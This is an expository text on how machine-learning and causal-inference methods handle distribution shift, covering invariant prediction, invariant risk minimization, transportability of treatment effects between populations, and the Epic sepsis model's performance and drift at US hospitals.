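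### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a general method for finding the direct causes of an outcome. They assume that some set of measured variables S* predicts the outcome Y in the same way in every environment e:

Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ* + εᵉ

Here X contains all the measured variables, γ* gives their weights (zero for variables outside S*), and μ is a constant. The error ε has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the variables in S*. The variables may be distributed differently at each site. The faster of their two versions works as follows.

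1. Take a set S of variables, fit one regression to the pooled data using only those variables, and compute the residuals, meaning each actual outcome minus its prediction.
2. Test whether the residuals have the same mean and the same variance in each environment as in the others, with a correction for the number of tests. Reject S if the p-value is below α.
3. Repeat for every possible set, including the empty one.
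4. Report the variables that appear in every accepted set.

In the two-hospital example, suppose that half the images at each site carry the mark, that 10% of patients without an opacity have pneumonia, and that the mark adds no information once the opacity is known. Because pneumonia is a yes-or-no outcome, the variance of the residuals depends on how common opacities are. It would differ between these sites even if the relation between opacity and pneumonia were the same. For models of such outcomes, Peters and colleagues suggest comparing only the means of the residuals. With plenty of data, this version of the test gives these results for the four possible sets.

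| Set | Pneumonia rate at site A | Pneumonia rate at site B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 40% overall | 22% overall | Rejected |
| Mark | 60% with, 20% without | 20% with, 24% without | Rejected |
| Opacity | 70% with, 10% without | 70% with, 10% without | Accepted |
| Opacity and mark | 70% with opacity, 10% without, whatever the mark | The same | Accepted |

Opacity is the only variable in both accepted sets, so the method reports opacity alone.

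With probability at least 1 − α, every reported variable belongs to S*. This holds because S* is one of the sets tested, and a valid test accepts it with probability at least 1 − α. When S* is accepted, the variables common to all accepted sets must belong to it. No correction for the number of sets is needed, because a variable outside S* can be reported only if the test wrongly rejects S*.

The method guarantees a limit on how often it includes a variable that isn't a cause, but it can still miss true causes. With a single environment, the empty set passes and the method reports nothing. In simulations of 100 scenarios, the method of Peters and colleagues kept the rate of false inclusions at or below the intended 5%, while the error rates of competing methods reached 40% or more. But it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 scenarios, compared with 54 for a competitor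 without the guarantee. The reported variables may also be too few to make a stable predictor. If two scanners record the same cause under different names, a set with either record can pass, and the method will then report neither.

Three of the assumptions are hard to meet with X-rays. First, the method needs a modest number of meaningful variables. Twenty variables give over a million possible sets, and an X-ray has many thousands of pixels. Second, except in special cases, nothing unmeasured may influence both the outcome and its supposed causes. Third, the environments must not be defined by the outcome or by anything it affects. Dividing patients by type of scanner would break this rule if doctors order portable scans for patients because they have pneumonia.

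The environment must also not change the outcome directly, a condition the opacity example overlooks. Pneumonia causes opacities. Suppose an opacity appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it, at every hospital. By Bayes' rule, 81% of patients with an opacity would have pneumonia at Mount Sinai's rate of 34.2%, but only 9% would at the NIH rate of 1.2%. The check would reject a valid medical sign because of label shift. The stable relation here is the frequency of opacities among patients with pneumonia, so a tester has to know the direction of causation before choosing what to compare.

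The labeling method complicates this further. If a radiologist decides the label by looking at the image, the image in a sense causes the label, and the relation may hold across sites even when the disease rate changes. But the software that Zech and colleagues used to label Mount Sinai's images counted a case as positive even when the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so the same image could get different labels at different hospitals.

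### Training a network to find invariant features

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a way to apply the idea to raw images, where nobody has listed the variables in advance. Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the data and minimises the average error. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation Φ, a way of turning an image into features, for which one classifier w is the best possible at every training site:

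minimise over Φ and w: Σ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), summing over the training environments e

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e

Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying the classifier to the features. Solving this exactly is very hard, so the practical version replaces the condition with a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

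Φ now produces the prediction, and w is a number that multiplies it. The gradient measures how quickly the error at one site would change if w scaled all the predictions up or down. If scaling would reduce the error at any site, the predictor is not optimal there and incurs a penalty weighted by λ.

If the two hospitals contribute equal numbers of marked images, and the model predicts a 40% chance of pneumonia for each image, the squared-error gradient is 2 × 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.16 at site A and 2 × 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.2) = +0.16 at site B. The penalty is then λ × (0.0256 + 0.0256), or about 0.05λ. Predicting 70% for images with an opacity gives a gradient of zero at both sites, so there is no penalty.

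Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits that they had coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model using only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, because the network had mostly learned to use colour. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9% respectively. A network given the digits in grey scored 73.0% on the test environment.

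### How many hospitals it would take

The coloured digits have one misleading feature, but an X-ray may have hundreds. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in which some features have the same relation to the label at every site, while others, called environmental features, have a relation that varies by site. If the image is a linear mixture of these features, then even with unlimited data from each site, IRM finds the right predictor only when there are more training sites than environmental features.

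Unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose brightness is higher in pneumonia images by 3 units at site A and 1 unit at site B, while contrast is higher by 1 unit at A and 3 at B, and both vary equally at both sites. Neither feature is stable, but their sum is higher by 4 units at each site. A predictor that adds this sum to the real signs of disease satisfies the invariant risk minimization (IRM) condition and has a lower training error than one that uses the real signs alone, so IRM selects it. Data from a third hospital where both differences are 1 unit would show that the sum is unstable, but with a third unstable feature, a fourth hospital would be needed.

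Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a large number of environments is enough in the linear case, but they called this result pessimistic because two had often been enough in their experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues later showed that a large number is also necessary in their model.

When features combine in more complicated ways, adding training sites may not help unless they roughly cover the range of possible sites. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on nearly all the training data, so it incurs almost no penalty. At a site that differs enough from the training sites, however, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and it is wrong almost every time if the environmental features' relation to the label reverses there. This proves that such a predictor exists and that its penalty is nearly the same as a good predictor's, but not that training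 would always find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that the penalty used in practice can miss the intended invariance even when the training environments are representative.

### Comparisons with ordinary training, 2020 to 2026

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, soon tested it against ordinary training on equal terms in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built a test suite called DomainBed, with seven image datasets and nine training methods. They held out one environment at a time, trained on the rest, and repeated the whole study three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. On the held-out environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0%, and the best method 67.2%.

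The results depend heavily on how the researcher chooses settings such as λ. On the coloured digits, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when the researchers chose settings using data from the training environments. When they used data from the hidden environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM therefore had a clear advantage only when the researchers used labelled data from the environment where the model would be applied, which a developer preparing for an unknown hospital does not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that every such method assumes some kind of invariance that nobody can test in advance.

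Later comparisons have mostly agreed. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compared published results on WILDS, a benchmark of difficult shifts, and found that most methods, including IRM, performed about as well as ordinary training, although its own method did better on almost every dataset. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tried several alternative training objectives on motion data from phones. None significantly beat ordinary training overall, and some did significantly worse.

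Better starting features have helped more than special training objectives. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training in DomainBed averaged 85.7%. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 98.6% from ordinary training on features from a large version of CLIP, and telling the model each picture's style did not improve the result. But CLIP was trained on a huge collection of internet images that probably included many cartoons and sketches, so the style held out for testing may not have been new to it. A large model would not have this advantage with a scanner whose images never appeared online.

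Shortcuts remain a problem for chest X-ray models. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a comparison across four public X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently robust and the main causes of failure were in the datasets. *RoentMod* (2025) addresses shortcuts more directly by digitally adding one disease at a time to real X-rays and training on the edited images as well as the originals. This largely removed the shortcuts tested, but the model still predicted pneumonia too often when an image contained an added lung mass. Models trained on much larger collections did better on X-rays from other hospitals.

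### What a passed test covers

Comparing a model's results across sites won't reveal a shortcut that works at every site. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so X-rays that show a collapsed lung often show a drain too. A network that detects drains could do well at every hospital yet miss newly arrived patients who have no drain and most need the diagnosis. To find this fault, someone has to compare the network's results for treated and untreated patients.

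A model can also pass a test because there is too little data to detect a drop in performance, which is a weakness of the Indiana results. The network trained at NIH scored 0.750 at NIH and 0.725 at Indiana, and the difference was not significant. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, and the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 0.644 to 0.807, so the data are consistent with either a serious drop or a small improvement. The same network did significantly worse at Mount Sinai, and a developer who had tested it only at Indiana would have had no warning of that drop.

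Even if a developer picked three hospitals at random and the model truly worked at all three, it could still fail at up to 63% of hospitals, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 randomly chosen hospitals with no failures. Hospitals that share their data are seldom a random sample, so to judge whether the model will work at a particular new hospital, the developer needs either outcome data from that hospital or a causal argument about how its patients and procedures differ from those at the tested hospitals.

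## Working out what carries over to a new population: a treatment effect moved between two cities

Researchers have run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know how well the treatment would work in New York, where people are older on average. For New York, they only have records of who lives there, who takes the treatment and who recovers. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) use this example in *External Validity* to show how and when a causal argument can replace a second trial.

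Suppose the trial and the population records give these figures:

| | Recover untreated | Recover treated | Effect | Share of Los Angeles | Share of New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 80% | 50% |
| Old | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 20% | 50% |

The average effect in Los Angeles is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 points. The obvious estimate for New York is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 points. Whether that estimate is right depends on why the two cities differ, which the table does not show.

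### Seeing a treatment and giving one

P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people who happen to have taken treatment x. P(y | do(x)) is its probability if someone gave x to everybody. The two can favor different treatments. In an example from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026), doctors give an old drug to the oldest 20% of patients and a new drug to everyone else. With one choice of numbers, nobody on the old drug recovers, while 37.5% of those on the new drug do. Yet 40% would recover if everybody took the old drug, against 30% if everybody took the new one. The new drug looks better only because doctors give it to healthier people.

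A randomised trial estimates P(y | do(x)) directly, because it assigns treatment at random. Without a trial, researchers can sometimes compute P(y | do(x)) from ordinary records and causal assumptions. It is then identifiable, meaning that any two causal models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data also give the same value for it.

### Selection nodes and the transport formula

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In this example, X is the treatment, Y is recovery and Z is age. Age affects both whether people seek treatment and whether they recover, and treatment affects recovery, so the diagram has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. A dashed two-headed arc between X and Y stands for unmeasured factors that affect both, such as income.

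To compare two cities, Pearl and Bareinboim add selection nodes, drawn as squares and labelled S. An arrow from S to a variable means that the process producing that variable may differ between the cities. If a variable has no such arrow, the process is the same in both. The age example has one such arrow, S → Z.

With an asterisk for New York, the derivation takes two lines:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)), summing over the ages z

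= Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first line splits New Yorkers by age. The second replaces P*(z | do(x)) with P*(z), because a treatment cannot change anyone's age. It also replaces New York's age-specific recovery rates with those from Los Angeles, because the only path from S to Y in a randomised trial runs through age. People of the same age who get the same treatment therefore have the same chance of recovery in either city. The resulting transport formula combines the trial results from Los Angeles with the age distribution of New York. It gives 50% recovery with treatment and 30% without, an effect of 20 percentage points.

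The formula holds for any set of pre-treatment variables Z that researchers measure in both cities and that is "S-admissible". A set is S-admissible if Y is independent of S given X and Z once all arrows into X are deleted, as they are under randomisation. The trial must also include every group found in New York. The formula still holds if there is a selection node on X, because even if New Yorkers are keener to take the treatment, that doesn't change its effect on them.

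Carrying over only the effect, and not the recovery rates, requires weaker assumptions. If young New Yorkers recovered 5 percentage points more often than young Angelenos both with and without treatment, their rates would differ but the effect would still be 10 points. *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure* (2026) formalizes this distinction. Equal average outcomes within each group imply equal effects, but not the reverse.

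### The same figures with a different diagram

Now suppose Z is proficiency in English, and nobody recorded age. Proficiency doesn't affect treatment or recovery, but it is related to age, which does. The figures in the table could be the same, with "less proficient" and "more proficient" in place of "young" and "old".

If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers merely learn English earlier, the difference in proficiency is irrelevant. The effect in New York is then 14 points, and reweighting by proficiency would wrongly give 20. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that every distribution of treatment, recovery and proficiency that fits this account also fits the diagram in which Z is age, so to choose between them someone has to know what the variable is and why it differs between the cities.

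A third formula applies when Z is a variable between treatment and outcome, such as a blood marker that the drug lowers. Suppose patients on the drug recover 80% of the time if their marker falls and 40% if it doesn't. The marker falls in 70% of treated patients in Los Angeles but only 50% in New York, because people there respond less to the drug. The formula weights the two recovery rates by how often each marker result occurs among New Yorkers who take the drug, P*(z | x). This gives a recovery rate with treatment of 60% in New York, compared with 68% in Los Angeles. The formula requires that no unmeasured factor affects both the marker and treatment, or both the marker and recovery.

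### When the outcome itself may differ

The cities might also differ in something that directly affects recovery, such as the quality of aftercare. The diagram then needs an arrow S → Y, and the age-specific effects of 10 and 30 points may not hold in New York.

This alone does not always rule out an answer. If no unmeasured factor influences both treatment and recovery, New York's own records are enough, because treated and untreated people of the same age are comparable. The Los Angeles trial then adds nothing. If there is such a factor, the trial and the records together cannot determine the effect in New York. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) prove this in *Transportability of Causal Effects* by constructing two models that match on all the available data but give different answers.

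A story can illustrate their construction. Half the people in each city have a hidden trait, and outside the trial only those with the trait take the treatment. In Los Angeles, people recover only if they have the trait and go untreated, or lack it and get treated. So nobody recovers outside the trial, while in the trial half of the treated group and half of the untreated group recover. In New York, the records show that everybody recovers. The rule may be reversed there, so that people recover only if they have the trait and get treated, or lack it and go untreated. Or New Yorkers may recover regardless of trait or treatment.

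| Rule in New York | Los Angeles records | Los Angeles trial, treated | New York records | New York, if everyone were treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone recovers | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A trial of a million people in Los Angeles would estimate the 50% in the third column very precisely but would not distinguish between the two rules. The argument has the same form as the earlier proof that unlabelled inputs do not determine a model's accuracy.

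In that story the treatment makes no difference on average under either rule, but the size of an effect can be undetermined too. Suppose half of New Yorkers take the treatment, and 60% of them recover, compared with 40% of the others. We can't tell from the records how many of the takers would have recovered without it, or how many of the others would have recovered with it. If everyone took it, between 30% and 80% would recover, and if nobody did, between 20% and 70%. The average effect could therefore be anything from −40 to +60 percentage points.

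### What the identification algorithm returns

For larger diagrams, researchers use the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain "do". Depending on which paths the diagram contains, they may add or remove an observation, exchange an action for an observation, or add or remove an action. They try to reach an expression in which every term comes from either the trial or the target population's records. Finding the right sequence of steps by hand is hard, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

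Bareinboim and Pearl therefore give an algorithm, sID, that takes the selection diagram and the effect to be estimated. It splits the problem into groups of variables linked by unmeasured common causes. For each group, it tests whether the trial result carries over unchanged and, if not, whether the target's records are enough. It returns either a transport formula or a part of the diagram called an s-hedge. If it returns an s-hedge, no formula exists, because one can build from it two models that produce the same data but different effects, like those in the story.

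The algorithm is sound, meaning any formula it returns is correct, and complete, meaning it finds a formula whenever one exists. An earlier procedure of theirs was sound but not complete, so when it found no formula, the user couldn't tell whether none existed or the procedure had missed one.

sID is complete only relative to the diagram and data it is given, and only when no other assumptions are made. Where it returns no answer, a researcher may still get one by arguing that the treatment harms nobody or that its effect is linear, or by measuring something new. When the corresponding algorithm for a single population fails, it returns graphs that *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026) uses to look for measurements that would help.

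The theorems have needed some correction. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) confirms that the single-population algorithm is complete but corrects a well-known description of when it fails. That description implied that if the effect of setting one variable is not identifiable, the effect of setting it together with another is not identifiable either. In the counterexample, the joint effect is identifiable although one of the single effects is not. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) suggests that a theorem about combining several source populations has the same flaw.

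### Predictive models

A diagnostic model estimates P(y | x) rather than a treatment effect, but the same diagrams show which of its inputs are safe to use elsewhere. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) describes a model that predicts lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which is missing from the data, causes cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so the selection node points to aspirin.

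An ordinary model learns that aspirin users often have cancer, since many of them smoke. This association is misleading at a hospital that gives aspirin to everyone over 60. Leaving aspirin out does not solve the problem, because aspirin also affects chest pain. No input or combination of inputs has a stable relation to cancer, so a method that only selects inputs would have to use none of them and give every patient the same estimate.

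Subbaswamy and colleagues instead delete the unstable part of the model, a method they call graph surgery. They predict as if someone had assigned aspirin by decree:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

Suppose 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of the rest have pain. With aspirin, those figures fall to 40% and 5%. A patient in pain then has a 31% chance of cancer without aspirin and 47% with it, because pain that persists despite aspirin is stronger evidence of cancer. The estimate accounts for aspirin's effect on pain but doesn't use aspirin as evidence of whether the patient smokes, so it stays valid when the prescribing policy changes. Unlike the invariance tests used on the X-rays, this method can work with data from a single hospital, but it requires the diagram.

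Graph surgery gains stability by discarding information, which can make its predictions less accurate. In simulations, ordinary regression predicted better than graph surgery when conditions were close to those in training, and much worse when they were far from them. Subbaswamy and colleagues also predicted hourly bicycle rentals in one season from data on the other three, using a diagram they had guessed. Graph surgery had the lowest error in three of eight tests. In the others, anchor regression, which assumes that shifts have a limited size, did best or tied for best. In one season, graph surgery's squared error was 54.8, compared with 47.7 for ordinary regression. Either the diagram was wrong or the seasons did not differ enough to justify discarding information.

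### Bounds when exact transport fails

If the data and assumptions do not determine the treatment effect in the target population, they may still limit it to a range. In *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026) assume that, among similar patients given the same treatment, the probability of any outcome in the target population is between 1/Λ and Λ times its probability in the trial. Setting Λ to 1 gives the transport formula, and a very large Λ leaves only the limits set by the outcome's possible values.

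In the two-city example, Λ = 1.1 turns the estimate of 20 points into a range from about 12 to 27. The range first includes zero when Λ reaches about 1.29. The data cannot determine Λ, but reporting this tipping point lets readers judge whether a difference of that size is plausible.

Sometimes the range of possible effects includes both benefit and harm. *Post-Progression Treatment Regimes and the Limits of Cross-Trial Survival Transport* (2026) simulates cancer trials in which survival depends partly on the treatments patients receive after their disease worsens. Under three plausible patterns of later treatment, the drug's effect on survival in the target population was +1.49, +0.66 or −1.26 months. Reweighting patients by their characteristics could not correct for these differences. An estimator given the pattern of later treatment was off by at most 0.05 months on average, so knowing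 local treatment practice helped more than further data on the patients would have.

For predictive models, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, compute the highest error a classifier could have in any target population compatible with the source data and the diagram. They simulated three classifiers:

| Inputs used | Error, source 1 | Error, source 2 | Error, one target |
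|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of the outcome and an unstable sign | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A stable consequence of the outcome | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier with the unstable sign looks best in both source populations, but its error could reach 90% in the worst compatible target. The other two keep roughly their source performance in every compatible target. So a good stable predictor doesn't have to be a cause, just as an opacity on an X-ray can be a reliable sign of pneumonia without causing it.

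Jalaldoust and colleagues applied the same analysis to the coloured digits from the experiments on invariant risk minimization. If the link between colour and label could change in any way, the worst-case error was about 95% for ordinary training and 65% for invariant risk minimization. Guessing would give 50%. Their own training method reached 25%, the lowest possible error. They acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, because their method also received a diagram showing that only the colour mechanism could change.

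### What data can test and what someone must assume

Some parts of the argument can be checked, and overlap is the simplest to check. If the trial admitted nobody over 75, the age records will show it, and the transport formula will have no recovery rate to use for 80-year-old New Yorkers. Such gaps are common because trials often have strict entry criteria. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) proposes changing the target population on only some characteristics, which improves overlap but answers the question for a somewhat different group of people.

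A diagram can also imply that certain variables are independent once others are known, and data can contradict this. The age diagram implies that people of the same age and treatment status recover equally often in the two cities' ordinary records. Different recovery rates would show that the diagram is wrong, but equal rates wouldn't show that it is right, since differences between the cities in treatment effects and in who seeks treatment might cancel out. The test can't be run when the target data contain no outcomes, as in the setting of Asiaee and colleagues.

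The analyst has to assume the rest. Data on proficiency could not show whether the cities' age distributions differed, and both rules for New York fitted every available record. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) lists what the standard theory assumes: both populations have the same variables and the same arrows, and the analyst knows which mechanisms may have changed.

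The main objection to this approach is that researchers rarely have such a diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram. They reply that researchers who use other methods rely on the same kind of knowledge without stating it, and write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A doctor who applies the 14-point result directly in New York assumes that the cities have no relevant differences, and a statistician who reweights by age assumes that age is the only relevant difference.

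This reply is a fair criticism of the alternatives, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) suggests, as a fallback, algorithms that can infer parts of a diagram from data. However, as Park and Lee note, observational data generally fit more than one diagram. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to look for suitable adjustment variables when the diagram is unknown.

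An analyst who can't choose between diagrams can at least work out the answer under each. In the two-city example, the answer is 20 points if Z is age, and 14 if Z is proficiency and the cities have the same mix of ages. If aftercare may differ and unmeasured factors influence who takes the treatment, the analyst can get only a wide range. The facts needed to choose are often local. A company that sells a cancer model can know that aspirin relieves pain everywhere, but it has to ask each hospital how its doctors prescribe it.

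## A hospital sepsis alert: vendor, hospital and regulator

The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used prediction models in American hospitals, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. The model relied partly on how local doctors prescribe. Its developer, Epic Systems, also sells the electronic record software the model runs in. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's record software. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

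The first version, released in 2018, computes a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. It is a regression that combines the patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures, with the same weights at every hospital. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts a nurse or doctor.

The drugs include antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. The order therefore predicts sepsis well but is little use as a warning. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect at the University of Michigan in *Evaluation of sepsis prediction models before onset of treatment*. The model's AUROC was 0.62 when they included only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they also excluded scores from after doctors had recognised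 the illness.

### How Michigan switched off the alerts

In spring 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan complained that the model was raising too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first Covid-19 patient. In their letter *The clinician and dataset shift in artificial intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a concept shift, and that the hospital's committee for clinical AI took the model out of use.

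Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). They used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives daily averages for all 24 hospitals together.

| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
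| 3 weeks before first Covid-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to 14%. The other seven points correspond to 410 extra alerts a day, which must have come from new patients or from patients who were sicker than before.

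Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures do not show whether the shift was harmful. Covid-19 can itself cause organ failure, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals designed their response to a sepsis alert for bacterial infections.

### A weak model before the pandemic

More seriously, even before Covid-19 the model predicted sepsis less accurately than Epic had reported. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 Michigan patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

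Hospital Pharmacy Europe misread these figures as the share of sepsis cases that the model identified. The real share was much lower, at 33% with an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those stays involved sepsis. A doctor who reassessed a patient each time the score passed the threshold would have needed 109 assessments to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, the model flagged only 183 in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

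The two sets of figures differ partly because Epic defined sepsis using billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical signs to determine when it began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team accepts that Epic's analysis "isn't wrong" but calls its definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. When the researchers included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, the AUROC rose sharply to 0.80, which is within Epic's range, though a warning at that stage is much less useful.

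Epic replied in the press that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and ignored the tuning that a hospital must do before using the model. This is a reasonable point about the number of alerts, which depends on the threshold. But it does not explain the AUROC, because changing the threshold does not affect the AUROC and hospitals could not retrain the first version of the model on their own patients.

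Test results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version. Some of this variation comes from how researchers chose the scores to evaluate, and some from real differences between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which covered two county emergency departments, is one of several studies that found poor performance.

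### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees trained on each hospital's own data. Epic also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and signs of organ failure.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model identified 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

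| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four health systems, where the old one's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But each system needed a different threshold to reach the same sensitivity, so the vendor could not have recommended one threshold that would do this for all four. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the cases it caught at 14.

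The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. They made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The model therefore gave a usable warning in about 42% of all cases there (0.7 × 0.6).

The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and these orders are part of the definition of sepsis that the researchers used to judge the alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this effect was limited, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived.

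By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. All four sites in the study had retrained the model on their own patients, so the results do not show how well it works without retraining.

### Which checks would have caught the change

In spring 2020, the simplest useful check would have been to track the share of patients with an alert. This requires neither outcomes nor Epic's training data. It is a basic form of black box shift detection, which tests for changes in a model's predictions.

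Suppose a hospital has 900 patients, 9% of whom normally trigger an alert each day, and a monitor raises an alarm when that share exceeds 12%. If each day's patients are treated as an independent sample, chance alone will set off the alarm about once in three years. At a hospital that followed the 24-hospital average, the share would have been 11% in the second week after the first Covid-19 case, and the monitor would probably not have raised an alarm. In the third week the share would have been 15%, and the monitor would almost certainly have raised one. Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth week, so the monitor might have given about a week's extra warning.

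Tracking the number of alerts would have been slower. The number fell slightly in the second week because the hospitals were emptying, and in the third week it was only 6% above its pre-pandemic peak.

A two-sample test on temperatures, oxygen levels and reasons for admission would probably have detected the change about as early. But it would also have raised an alarm if a strike had stopped planned operations, even if the model still worked well for the patients still being admitted.

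Monitoring the errors directly is easier for sepsis than for many diseases, because software can apply the Sepsis-3 criteria to hospital records within days. In Michigan's 2018–2019 data, about 22 stays a day triggered an alert, and 12% of those patients had sepsis. By Hoeffding's inequality, showing that this share had fallen to 6% would take about 420 such stays, or 19 days, which is only slightly faster than the nurses were. The result could also be misleading, because a Covid-19 patient with failing organs can meet the Sepsis-3 criteria if a doctor orders cultures and gives antibiotics as a precaution. The measured accuracy of the alerts might then have risen even as they became less useful.

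Checking patients one at a time would have been less reliable. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model that labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of scoring them. This could help with missing or wrong data. But a Covid-19 patient with a fever, fast breathing and low oxygen can look much like a patient with bacterial pneumonia, a common condition in any sepsis model's training data, so the check might not flag the case.

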